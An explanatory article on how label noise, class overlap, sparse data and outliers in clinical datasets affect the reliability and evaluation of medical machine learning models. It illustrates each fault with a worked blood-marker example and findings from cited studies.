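# Dataset quality and the reliability of machine learning in medicine: wrong labels, class overlap, too few samples and outliers

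## What can be wrong with a clinical dataset, and why does it put patients at risk?

Clinical machine learning uses algorithms that learn from the records of past patients to estimate something about new ones, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour or whether a patient on a ward will get worse overnight. Dataset quality here means how well those records suit this purpose. Hospitals write most of them to treat and bill people, and many of their faults matter little to a doctor who knows the patient but can mislead an algorithm that has only the record.

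Four kinds of fault recur in clinical datasets. Label noise is a recorded diagnosis or outcome that differs from the true one. Class overlap occurs where patients with the same measurements have different true outcomes. A sparse region contains a kind of patient with too few records to estimate a risk from. An outlier is a record far from the others, either because somebody made an error or because the patient really is unusual. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same list (noisy data, overlapping classes, too few samples, unexplored regions) as reasons why a model departs from the relation it approximates. It also adds wrong modelling assumptions, which are a fault of the model rather than the data.

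### From records to a risk

A record consists of features and a label. The features are what the hospital knew at the time of the prediction, such as age, blood pressure, a laboratory value or the pixels of an image. The label is the outcome or diagnosis that the model has to predict, usually 1 for patients who had it and 0 for patients who did not. With two features, each patient can be plotted as a point on graph paper. With fifty, the geometry is the same but can't be drawn. The space that contains these points is called the feature space, and similar patients lie close together in it. A classifier is a rule that assigns a class or a probability to every point in the space, including points where no past patient lies.

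The true risk p(x) is the share of all patients with exactly the measurements x who would have the outcome. It is written p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y for the true outcome. Nobody observes p(x), because each record shows only whether one patient had the outcome. The algorithm therefore estimates it by comparing a family of candidate formulas. It penalizes each formula for the distance between its estimates and the recorded labels, averages that penalty over the training records and keeps the formula with the smallest average. That formula gives the estimated risk, p̂(x).

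Even a careful estimate can mislead. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) trace the error to different steps of this procedure. The measurements may not fully determine the outcome, so even p(x) gives only a probability. The family may contain no formula that matches p(x). Or the algorithm may pick a poor formula from it because the training records are few or bad.

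Patients who make up 0.4% of the records carry only 0.4% of the weight in the average, so a formula can be very inaccurate for them and still score well overall. The algorithm also treats every recorded label as correct, because it has nothing to check the labels against.

### A thousand patients and one blood marker

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has the records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom deteriorated. The only feature is a blood marker with four levels.

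| Marker | Patients | Deteriorated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Normal | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Raised | 180 | 72 | 40% |
| High | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The raised group shows class overlap. Its 180 patients have the same measurement, but 72 deteriorated and 108 did not, and nothing in the records distinguishes them. Even the best possible model can do no better than assign each of them a 40% risk of deterioration. The normal group overlaps too, but its odds are lopsided enough to be useful. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) describes two forms that overlap can take in the clinic when there is more than one feature. All of a patient's features may lie in the range that both outcomes share, or one feature may point clearly to one diagnosis while another points to a different one.

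The very low group has only four patients. All four deteriorated, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 40% to 100%, so the true risk might be no higher than in the raised group. For 16 events in 16 patients, the interval starts near 79%.

The risk a model assigns to those four patients depends on its family of formulas. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits a curve that either rises or falls across the marker's whole range. Here it rises, because patients with raised or high levels outnumber those with very low levels by 49 to 1, so the very low patients get the lowest estimated risk in the hospital. A decision tree sorts patients into branches and often has a minimum branch size. If the minimum is five, the four very low patients share a branch with the 800 normal ones and get that branch's risk of 12 in 804, or about 1.5%.

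Houston and Cosma define outliers as records with few others near them, so the patients with very low values are outliers too. In their account, an outlier on the far side of its own class may be easy to predict, while an equally remote one towards the opposite class may well be misclassified. The patients with high values are easy to predict because they are extreme in a direction that already means danger. The patients with very low values lie beyond the normal group, on what looks like the safe side.

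An outlier can also be a mistake. If a clerk misplaced a decimal point, a healthy patient with a normal value could end up in the very low group, and that one record would lower the group's observed risk from 100% to 80%.

Label noise is a problem partly because it is not visible in the table. Suppose that a random 2% of the labels in the normal group are wrong. About 16 of the 792 patients who stayed well would then be recorded as having deteriorated, nearly all of the eight who did deteriorate would keep the correct label, and the recorded risk would rise from 1% to 3%. Someone with only the records cannot tell whether all 24 patients deteriorated or only eight did and the other 16 labels are wrong. Scores such as instance hardness, the average chance that several learning algorithms misclassify a record, can rank suspicious records but cannot by themselves distinguish a wrong label from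 an unexpected deterioration.

### Uncertainty that more records remove, and uncertainty that they do not

If the hospital collects data on ten times as many patients from the same wards, the raised group grows to 1,800, and the 95% interval around its 40% risk narrows from roughly 33–47% to 38–42%. The estimate is more precise, but the next patient with a raised marker still has a 40% risk, and no model can predict whether she will be among that 40%. The extra records help much more in the very low group, which grows from four patients to about 40, enough to show whether the first four were typical.

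Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the standard names for these two situations, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even when the true risk is known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more information. In their example, someone who has to guess whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but a dictionary would settle the word's meaning. A probability of 50% describes both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The distinction matters most when a system can delay or refuse a decision. One example is a reject option, a rule by which a model gives no prediction for some patients and refers them to a clinician.

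Both terms depend on which measurements are used. Overlap is irreducible only while those measurements stay fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. If another blood test were positive in the 72 patients with a raised result who deteriorated and negative in the other 108, the overlap would disappear without any new patients. But adding features replaces overlap with sparseness, because it spreads the same patients more thinly. Five more yes-or-no measurements would divide the 180 patients with a raised result among 32 combinations, an average of fewer than six patients each.

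Calling uncertainty "reducible" also assumes something about which data the hospital will go on to collect. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a deliberately simple example. All training records come from one region of feature space, and the outcome in a second region depends on a hidden fact that has no effect in the first. A single record from the second region removes the uncertainty about that region, while no number of additional records from the first reduces it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

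Real groups of patients share some physiology, so a hospital will seldom face a case this extreme. Young also works out the intermediate case, which is closer to ordinary practice. If a region supplies a share η of the records, we can learn almost nothing about it from n records until n is at least roughly 1/η. Very low values make up 0.4% of the example, or one patient in 250, so a hospital that wanted 100 such patients would need about 25,000 records. If ambulances take these patients straight to a specialist unit elsewhere, the hospital could collect records for decades and never have one.

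### Why average accuracy hides the danger

A risk turns into a decision when somebody sets a threshold and flags the patients above it. The usual measures then come from counting. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, define them as follows:

- Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the rule classifies correctly.
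- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the event whom the rule flags.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the event.

Five rules for the 1,000 patients give these results:

| Groups flagged | Events caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% | – |
| High | 16 | 0 | 91.6% | 16% | 100% |
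| High and very low | 20 | 0 | 92.0% | 20% | 100% |
| Raised, high and very low | 92 | 108 | 88.4% | 92% | 46% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 100% | 10% |

The rule that flags the high and very low groups is 92% accurate and raises no false alarms, but it catches only 20 of the 100 patients who deteriorate. No rule based on this marker can be more accurate, because 60% of patients in the raised group do not deteriorate. Also flagging the raised group lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points but catches 72 more of the patients who deteriorate.

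Part of the explanation is class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. A rule that flags nobody is 90% accurate here, and Van Calster and colleagues note that the stronger the imbalance, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone low risk. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, an editorial of June 2026, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues count accuracy inflated in this way among the routine weaknesses of the medical literature. But Houston and Cosma cite work in which imbalance does little harm as long as the classes have clear boundaries, and more as overlap grows. The example fits this pattern. The high patients are rare but cause no difficulty, while 72 of the 80 patients whom the most accurate rule misses belong to the overlapping group.

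Accuracy also counts a missed deterioration and a needless alarm as equal errors, which clinicians almost never do. Van Calster and colleagues want the threshold to be based on the consequences of each error. They illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A commonly recommended threshold for it is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets the right one. Among 894 women, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%, along with 164 women whose tumours were benign. Its accuracy was 79%. By the same standard, flagging the raised group in the example is easy to justify, because it produces only one and a half false alarms for each patient found.

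These measures all depend on a threshold, but a doctor may want the risk itself. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should have the event. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) illustrate the effect of poor calibration with two British models of cardiovascular risk, compared on two million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Accuracy can also fall when calibration improves. In the 2024 guidance, recalibrating ADNEX brought the predicted risks closer to the observed ones and improved sensitivity, but made accuracy at the 10% threshold markedly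 worse.

Calibration is an average over all patients given the same predicted risk, whereas a patient, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark, wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, recall the extreme case of a model that reports the overall event rate to every patient and is perfectly calibrated. The decision tree from the example is a subtler case. It predicts 1.5% for the merged branch of 804 patients, and 1.5% of them deteriorate. Its predictions of 40% and 100% are also right, so a calibration plot would show no fault. Yet the merged branch includes the four patients with very low values, who were given a risk of 1.5% and all deteriorated. At a 10% threshold the tree fails to flag them, which lowers its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Detecting this problem requires checking the predictions separately for each combination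 of measurements, and Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration in that strict sense unachievable in practice.

*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict death in hospital and found that most did not recognise patients in critical or worsening condition. Some models trained only on existing patient data missed about 66% of potentially fatal injuries, according to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025). Virginia Tech, the researchers' university, concluded in *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) that patient data alone are not enough to teach a model future risk. Too few extreme cases in the data are likely part of the cause, though a failed test alone cannot show whether the problem is the data or a badly chosen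 model.

### The four defects in two reviews of the field

Two recent reviews have tried to list all such problems in medicine. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) condenses 461 terms for aspects of data quality, drawn from 120 studies, into 15 dimensions in five clusters: measurement process, timeliness, representativeness, informativeness and consistency. METRIC is a checklist for judging training data against a particular intended use, but it does not yet supply a measure for each dimension. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model instead, and identifies eight kinds of disturbance that researchers test models against in 274 publications.

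| Defect | Among the 15 METRIC dimensions | Among the eight robustness concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Human-induced error (noisy labels) | Label noise |
| Class overlap | Not named; nearest is feature importance | Not named |
| Sparse regions | Depth of data (dataset size, coverage) | Not named; imbalanced data covers rare outcomes |
| Outliers | Human-induced error (outliers) | Input perturbations and alterations |

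Class imbalance has a place of its own in both, as target class balance in METRIC and as imbalanced data in the robustness review.

These problems do not all fit neatly into METRIC's dimensions. Schwabe and colleagues attribute outliers to human mistakes and give the example of a patient more than 150 years old. The four very low patients are not mistakes, so they belong under coverage, which concerns whether each relevant subgroup contains the variety of patients and outcomes found in reality. Label noise falls under several dimensions. A label can be wrong because the annotator lacks expertise, which METRIC files under source credibility, or become outdated when medical knowledge changes, which it files under timeliness.

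Schwabe and colleagues recommend that developers with limited time begin with six dimensions: the three that make up representativeness (variety, depth of data and target class balance), plus feature importance, distribution consistency and human-induced error. All four defects fall within those six if class overlap is counted under feature importance. The ranking is the researchers' estimate, and they say that work to measure the actual effect of each dimension is still in progress.

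The robustness review gives a rough idea of what that work has covered. Balendran and colleagues divided the publications into 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model and concept. Input perturbations account for 27% of them and imbalanced data for 3%, the smallest share of the eight concepts. Studies of label noise tend to focus on images and deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how much each problem harms patients, but they do mean that there is less evidence on ordinary tables of clinical measurements.

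Neither list names class overlap, probably because of how each review framed its search. METRIC lists properties that make a dataset unfit, and robustness means stability when something disturbs the model or its inputs. The overlap in the raised group involves neither a defect nor a disturbance. Its 180 records can all be complete, current and correct, yet 72 of the patients will deteriorate and 108 with the same marker will not. Only one METRIC dimension comes close to covering this problem, which is whether the hospital measured the right things.

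## Where do wrong labels come from, and what do they do to a model?

Labels, like blood pressure readings, can be wrong. A nurse can repeat a doubtful reading, but for many diagnoses the only way to check one expert's opinion is to ask another expert.

### How a wrong label gets into a record

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) traces inconsistent labels to four causes: too little information, too little expertise, slips, and tasks that call for personal judgement. Senior annotators still differ in their judgements. Among the examples the paper cites, agreement had a kappa of 0.34 for pathologists classifying proliferative breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression, and 0.085 for annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports.

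Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Cohen's version compares two people and Fleiss' version compares several. The correction matters most for rare findings. If two doctors each flag 10% of patients at random, they will agree on 82% of all patients, so two doctors who flag 10% each and agree on 91% have a kappa of 0.5. In *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, experts marked breathing events during sleep second by second. They agreed 94% of the time on whether an event was under way, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.32, because most seconds contain no event.

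Sleep laboratories have measured how closely their scorers agree. Scorers label each 30 seconds of a recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep, the lightest being N1. Across 50 subjects, *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* found a kappa of 0.714 overall, 0.861 for REM and 0.406 for N1. Two experts in *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* agreed about as closely overall, with a kappa of 0.702. But three raters in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached 0.932 overall and 0.867 even for N1. Raters can agree this closely because they are right or because they share the same habits, and kappa does not distinguish between the two.

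Software also produces labels. In CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs, it extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) followed the standard practice of counting CheXpert's "uncertain" labels as negative, which turns "possible consolidation" into no consolidation. The software cannot extract a finding that the radiologist saw but did not mention.

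Some labels record a decision that usually accompanies the disease. A billing code shows what the hospital charged for, and a course of antibiotics shows that a doctor suspected an infection. A transfer to intensive care shows that the patient got worse, but also that a bed was free and someone thought the transfer was worthwhile. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the decision, and it predicts the disease only to the extent that the two occur together.

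Finally, annotators make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* (Ding, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) treats these mistakes as random error because fatigue and distraction affect all classes alike. An annotator who misunderstands a definition, by contrast, makes errors mainly in one class. Whether errors are spread across classes or concentrated in one matters more than what caused them.

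### Three patterns of error

A transition matrix lists the probability of each recorded label for each true class. With two classes it needs only two numbers, a for false events and b for missed ones:

| True outcome | Recorded as well | Recorded as deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed well | 1 − a | a |
| Deteriorated | b | 1 − b |

Under uniform noise, a and b equal the same flip rate r. Under class-dependent noise, a and b differ, but all patients with the same true outcome have the same chance of a wrong label. Under instance-dependent noise, a and b also vary with the patient's features, so an ambiguous scan is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one.

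Most clinical labelling errors probably depend on the patient to some degree, which makes them hard to simulate. Ma and colleagues simulated them by training a network on correctly labelled images, then drawing each image's wrong label according to the probabilities the network gave to the other classes. An image therefore tended to get the label of a class it resembled.

### What the errors do to an estimated risk

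Consider patients with a true risk p and a uniform flip rate r. A recorded event can arise in two ways. Either the patient deteriorates and keeps the correct label, with probability (1 − r)p, or the patient stays well and gets the wrong one, with probability r(1 − p). The recorded risk is the sum:

(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

For the four groups of the blood-marker example, this gives:

| Marker | True risk | Recorded risk, 5% flips | Recorded risk, 20% flips |
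|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| Raised | 40% | 41% | 44% |
| High or very low | 100% | 95% | 80% |

Every risk moves towards 50%, and the low ones change most in relative terms. When 5% of labels are flipped, the 800 normal patients appear to have had about 47 deteriorations instead of eight. The groups stay in the same order as long as r is below 50%, so a model can still rank patients correctly. A threshold of 50% also still separates the same groups, but a lower one may not. For example, a hospital that flags everyone with a risk above 5% would now flag all 800 normal patients.

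Under class-dependent noise, a patient with true risk p has a recorded risk of a + (1 − a − b)p, where a is the chance that a negative case is labelled positive and b is the chance that a positive case is labelled negative. If staff fail to record 30% of deteriorations and never record a false one, each recorded risk is 70% of the true one. A patient with a true risk of 60% then appears at 42%, below a 50% threshold. Hospitals could calculate the true risk if they knew a and b, but they seldom do. Under instance-dependent noise, the error rates vary between patients, so no single a and b apply, and a group with a higher true risk than another can even have a lower recorded risk.

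Ding and colleagues tried the first two patterns on pulse recordings from a light sensor on the finger. Annotators had labelled about 78,000 half-minute recordings from 3,764 intensive-care patients as good or bad quality. The researchers flipped some of these labels before training, then tested the models on 2,683 recordings from 13 other patients, whose labels they left unchanged. After they flipped 10% of the training labels at random, two neural networks were still about 97% accurate. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 94.9%, and a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes, reached 91.8%. With half the labels flipped, the formula gives 50% for every recording, so the models can learn nothing from the labels. Their accuracies at that level ranged from 61% to 77%, around the 70% they would have reached by calling every recording good.

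Label noise degraded the predicted probabilities before it degraded accuracy. A network trained on clean labels gave nearly every recording with any artefact a probability of good quality close to zero. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the probabilities spread over a wide range, even for recordings without artefacts. A model can therefore look almost unaffected by label noise if accuracy is the only measure.

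The direction of the errors may matter too. In one of the networks, relabelling 10,000 bad recordings as good reduced accuracy by about 9% more than the same number of other flips did. Those 10,000 were 42% of the bad recordings, whereas 10,000 flips the other way would have affected only 18% of the good ones. Across all noise levels, though, the difference between the two directions was not statistically significant.

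### A perfect model with a sensitivity of 68%

Wrong labels in the test data distort the evaluation, even if the model itself is flawless. Suppose that a model flags exactly the 100 patients out of 1,000 who deteriorate, and that a random 5% of the test labels are wrong:

| | Recorded as deteriorated | Recorded as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged patients | 95 | 5 |
| 900 other patients | 45 | 855 |

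The records now contain 140 deteriorations, of which the model caught 95, an apparent sensitivity of 68%. The 45 patients it seems to have missed were never ill. Accuracy and precision are both 95%, so the label errors lower sensitivity the most, and they lower it further as the outcome gets rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, the same perfect model and the same 5% of errors give an apparent sensitivity of 16%.

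Wrong labels can also inflate a model's test score. If the training and test labels come from the same software or the same annotators, a model that reproduces their mistakes scores better than one that labels the patients correctly. Eight radiologists labelled the CheXpert test images independently of the software that extracted the training labels, so the two sets of labels at least don't share a source.

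### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues examined how disagreement between experts affects models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each labelled the same 60 records, chosen at random from about 80,000 hourly patient records. Each record contained six values: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen content of the inspired air, the oxygen saturation of the blood, the mean arterial pressure and the heart rate. The consultants graded each patient from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The researchers then trained a separate random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on each consultant's grades, so the 11 training sets differed only in their labels.

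Cross-validation within the 60 records measured how well each model reproduced the grades of the consultant it had learned from. The F1 scores, which here amount to the share of correct grades, ran from 0.50 to 0.77, and Fleiss' kappa at this stage was 0.383. For an external test, the researchers took 1,300 records from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and 1,300 from the last hour before a patient died there, all from HiRID, a database from Bern University Hospital. They counted a grade of A as a prediction of discharge and a grade of E as a prediction of death.

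In a second test with 1,064 patients, they replaced the random forests with single decision trees and combined the predictions from each patient's last five hours. The last two rows below come from the more lenient of two main ways of converting the combined grades:

| Agreement between the 11 models | Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,600 records | 0.255 | 0.236 |
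| Last hour before discharge | 0.21 | 0.174 |
| Last hour before death | 0.28 | 0.267 |
| Five hours before discharge | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| Five hours before death | 0.587 | 0.579 |

In the first test, kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed more about which patients were dying than about which were ready for discharge, the decision where staff might most want a second opinion.

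A model trained on one consultant's labels can reproduce that consultant's grading habits at another hospital, as happened with two of the consultants. One graded 10% of the Glasgow patients E and 3% C, while the other graded 2% E and 37% C. In Bern, the first consultant's model graded 11% of records E and 1% C, and the second's graded 1.5% E and 12.5% C. Both sets of labels were among the easiest to reproduce, so the consultants were each fairly consistent, and carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

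A common remedy is to take the majority vote. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 in the first Bern test. When the researchers restricted the vote to the consultants whose labels were easiest to learn, with internal scores above 0.7, the score rose to 0.438. They recommend checking for this "learnability" before seeking a consensus. The check may help detect inconsistent labels, but it provides little evidence that labels are correct, because the labels of a consultant who graded every patient C would be perfectly learnable. The restricted vote also had only a slight advantage in the lenient version of the five-hour test.

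The low scores reveal little about the consultants. Sixty records are very few for five grades, hardly any were graded E, and a patient can deserve an E without dying within the hour. The researchers also had no outcomes for the Glasgow patients, so nobody can say which consultant graded them best. The disagreement between the models is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on treating A and E as predictions of discharge and death. More records might have made the individual models more stable, but they would not have changed how each consultant grades patients.

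### Learning first, memorising later

Neural networks can also memorize wrong labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) explains how this happens. Training adjusts the network in many small steps, and each example influences these steps in proportion to the gap between the network's prediction and the example's label. At first the gaps are all similar, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns, and it begins to predict the true class even for many mislabelled examples. Once the network fits the majority, their influence shrinks. The gaps for the mislabelled examples remain large, so these examples dominate the later steps until the network reproduces their labels too.

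Liu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a simple linear classifier if it has nearly as many features as examples. But a logistic regression on an ordinary clinical table, with perhaps ten features and 10,000 patients, has too few parameters to memorise individual labels, and random errors mainly pull its estimates towards 50%, as in the formula above.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed the process in a small network that classified handwritten digits. With 40% of the training labels wrong, after five passes through the data it predicted the true digit for about 96% of the mislabelled images. After 200 passes it reproduced the wrong label for 98% of them. Ma and colleagues saw similar declines in medical images with a standard network and no protection against noise. The table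 gives the accuracy on test images at its highest point and at the end of training:

| Task and training labels | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20% random errors | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| Digits, 40% random errors | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| Bowel tissue, 20% random errors | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Bowel tissue, 50% random errors | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| Bowel tissue, 50% instance-dependent errors | 76.6% | 56.5% |
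| Retinal photographs, labels from community health workers | 61.5% | 46.4% |

In the two bowel tissue rows with 50% errors, the effect depended on the kind of error. When the errors were random, the network was at one stage of training nearly as good as with 20% of labels wrong, because with nine tissue types the true one was still the most common label. When the errors followed the appearance of the image, it never got above 77%, because the misleading pattern was part of what it learned first.

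Finding the right moment to stop training normally requires correct labels. Ma and colleagues also chose it with a noisy validation set, as a hospital would have to. For bowel tissue with 50% random label errors, this lowered the score by less than one percentage point. On CheXpert, it gave a score of 34.3%, worse than the 37.1% from training to the end.

Networks do not always fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks that processed all the data at every step fitted the wrong labels first. In an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), five networks memorised every random label and still performed close to their best on new images. Real mistakes may be worse than artificial ones, however. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks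 memorise human errors more easily than random ones, and attributes this to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous images.

### When a classifier can outperform its labels

Madill-Thomsen and Halloran (2024), in *Precision diagnostics in transplanted organs using microarray-assessed gene expression*, argue that a classifier can be more reliable than its training labels, contrary to what critics of clinical models often assume. They tested this on a system they helped to develop, which diagnoses rejection from the activity of about 19,000 genes in a biopsy. They deliberately inverted some of the clinical diagnoses of antibody-mediated rejection and trained the classifier on the result. Its errors on test biopsies stayed at 0% with up to 20% of the training labels inverted, and rose to 8% with 30% inverted. They attribute this tolerance to the classifier's reliance on the typical molecular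 pattern of rejection, which scattered mistakes do not change much.

The formula for recorded risk leads to the same conclusion. If gene activity separates the two groups completely, their true risks are 0% and 100%. Flipping 20% of the labels changes the recorded risks to 20% and 80%. A classifier only has to tell which side of 50% a biopsy's risk falls on, so it can still classify every biopsy correctly. Flipping 30% brings the recorded risks closer together, to 30% and 70%, and chance variation in a limited number of biopsies begins to cause errors. Madill-Thomsen and Halloran describe their conditions as simplified and expect classifiers to resist wrong labels less where the link between disease and gene expression is weak or variable.

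Sleep scoring, where label errors occur naturally, offers some evidence that a model can average out the quirks of individual experts. In one dataset from *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, the automatic scores agreed with individual experts at a kappa of 0.69, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.62. Averaging would not remove any mistake that the experts shared.

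The argument therefore holds when errors are unrelated to the features and there are enough records for them to average out. Randomly flipping a fraction r of the labels multiplies the observed difference in risk between two groups by 1 − 2r, so the number of records needed to detect the difference rises roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r)². This means nearly three times as many records at 20% flips and about six times as many at 30%. Errors are less likely to average out in small groups. Among the four patients with very low marker values, 20% flips would leave an 18% chance that at least half of the labels were wrong.

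The argument fails for systematic errors. Suppose that the hospital in the example uses transfer to intensive care as its label for deterioration, and that half of the 180 patients with a raised marker are frail. In each half, 36 of 90 patients deteriorate. Staff transfer all 36 of the robust patients who deteriorate but only nine of the frail ones, because they judge that intensive care would not help the other 27. The recorded risk is then 40% for robust patients and 10% for frail ones, and a model trained on these labels will associate frailty with lower risk. Ten times as many records would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

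An ordinary test would not reveal the problem either. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags only the robust patients and catches 36 of the 45 recorded deteriorations, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. But 72 patients actually deteriorated, so the model missed half of them.

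## What happens when patients with different outcomes look alike?

Of the 180 patients with a raised marker, 72 deteriorated and 108 did not. This class overlap limits the accuracy of any algorithm that has only the marker, because it cannot tell the two groups apart even if every label is correct.

### Errors that no rule can avoid

For patients with the same measurements, a yes-or-no rule has two options. If it flags them, it is wrong about those who stay well, a share of 1 − p. If it leaves them unflagged, it is wrong about those who deteriorate, a share of p. The smaller of the two, min(p, 1 − p), is the lowest error rate that any rule can reach in that group. If the observed risks in the example are the true ones, the errors add up as follows:

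| Marker | Patients | Most accurate choice | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | Flag | 0 |
| Normal | 800 | Do not flag | 8 |
| Raised | 180 | Do not flag | 72 |
| High | 16 | Flag | 0 |

The total is 80 errors in 1,000 patients, a minimum that statisticians call the Bayes error. Even a huge neural network could not do better with this marker, and it might do worse. If the records also contained admission numbers, a flexible model could use them to memorise which of the 180 patients deteriorated and make no errors on the training data. For a new patient with a raised marker, it would in effect copy the outcome of one past patient. Two patients from this group have different outcomes with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, so the model would be wrong 48% of the time, compared with 40% for a rule that flags nobody in the group.

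### Where the threshold belongs

Counting errors makes sense only if both kinds are equally bad. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging a patient with risk p costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and not flagging her costs p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a patient is a 50% risk, which gives the most accurate rule. Flagging a patient with a 40% risk is right if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For the normal group, with its 1% risk, a miss would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

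At a threshold of 10%, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms. The 80 misses of the most accurate rule are therefore equivalent to 720 false alarms. Flagging the raised group as well leaves eight misses, equivalent to 72 false alarms, and adds 108 actual false alarms, for a total of 180. The second rule makes 116 errors instead of 80, but their total weight is a quarter as large.

A model that outputs only yes or no has one trade-off between missed cases and false alarms built in. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) that clinical staff should be able to choose a threshold that suits their health system and the patient's values. Staff can do this only if the model gives them a probability.

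### What the likeliest label hides

A patient with a raised marker will most likely stay well. A model that reports only this prediction is right more often than if it predicted the opposite, but it gives the same prediction for a patient with a normal marker, whose risk is one fortieth as high.

Humpherys and Jones work through a case with several diagnoses. A patient comes to the emergency department with chest discomfort, and a model correctly estimates the probability of each possible cause. All the figures are invented for illustration:

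| Cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, given the cause | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 20 |

The patient's risk is 5.6%, the average of the risks in the third column weighted by the probabilities in the second. If the model reports only "reflux", a person or program using the result will look up the risk for reflux and find 0.1%. Humpherys and Jones separate two mistakes. The first is that the label discards the other 48% of the probability. The second is that the lookup applies the risk of patients who have reflux to a patient who only probably has it. A developer could avoid the second mistake without reporting probabilities by measuring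 how often patients labelled "reflux" die. That figure would account for missed dissections, but it would be the same for every patient with the label.

The difference can decide whether a patient gets a scan. If an insurer pays for imaging at a risk of 2% or more, this patient qualifies on her full risk but not on her label's risk. Humpherys and Jones prove that the two lead to the same decision if the label's risk is further from the threshold than the discarded probability times the largest difference in risk between the leading diagnosis and any other. Here that product is 24 percentage points and the label's risk is only 1.9 points below the threshold, so the condition isn't met.

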